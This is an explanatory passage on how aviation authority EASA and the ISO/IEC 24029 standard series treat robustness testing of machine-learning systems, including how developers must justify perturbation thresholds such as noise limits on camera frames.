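In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says applicants have to show, with evidence that includes robustness testing, that a system performs safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Authorities may also ask whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. The paper gives no limits for particular image changes. According to a summary EASA published of one of its research projects on approving machine learning, several areas still need research to find efficient and practicable ways of showing compliance.

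The ISO/IEC 24029 series has three parts. Part 1, a technical report from March 2021, gives an overview of methods. Part 2, on formal methods, became an international standard in August 2023. It recommends that developers set bounds on input properties such as pixel intensity. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in December 2025, and its public enquiry in Greece ran from 2 February to 27 March 2026.

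Part 3 does not set a threshold for any perturbation family either. Developers have to base each threshold on the task, the conditions of use and existing knowledge, and write down their reasons. Under the draft, a limit of 10 points on noisy frames could be justified for one camera but not for another.
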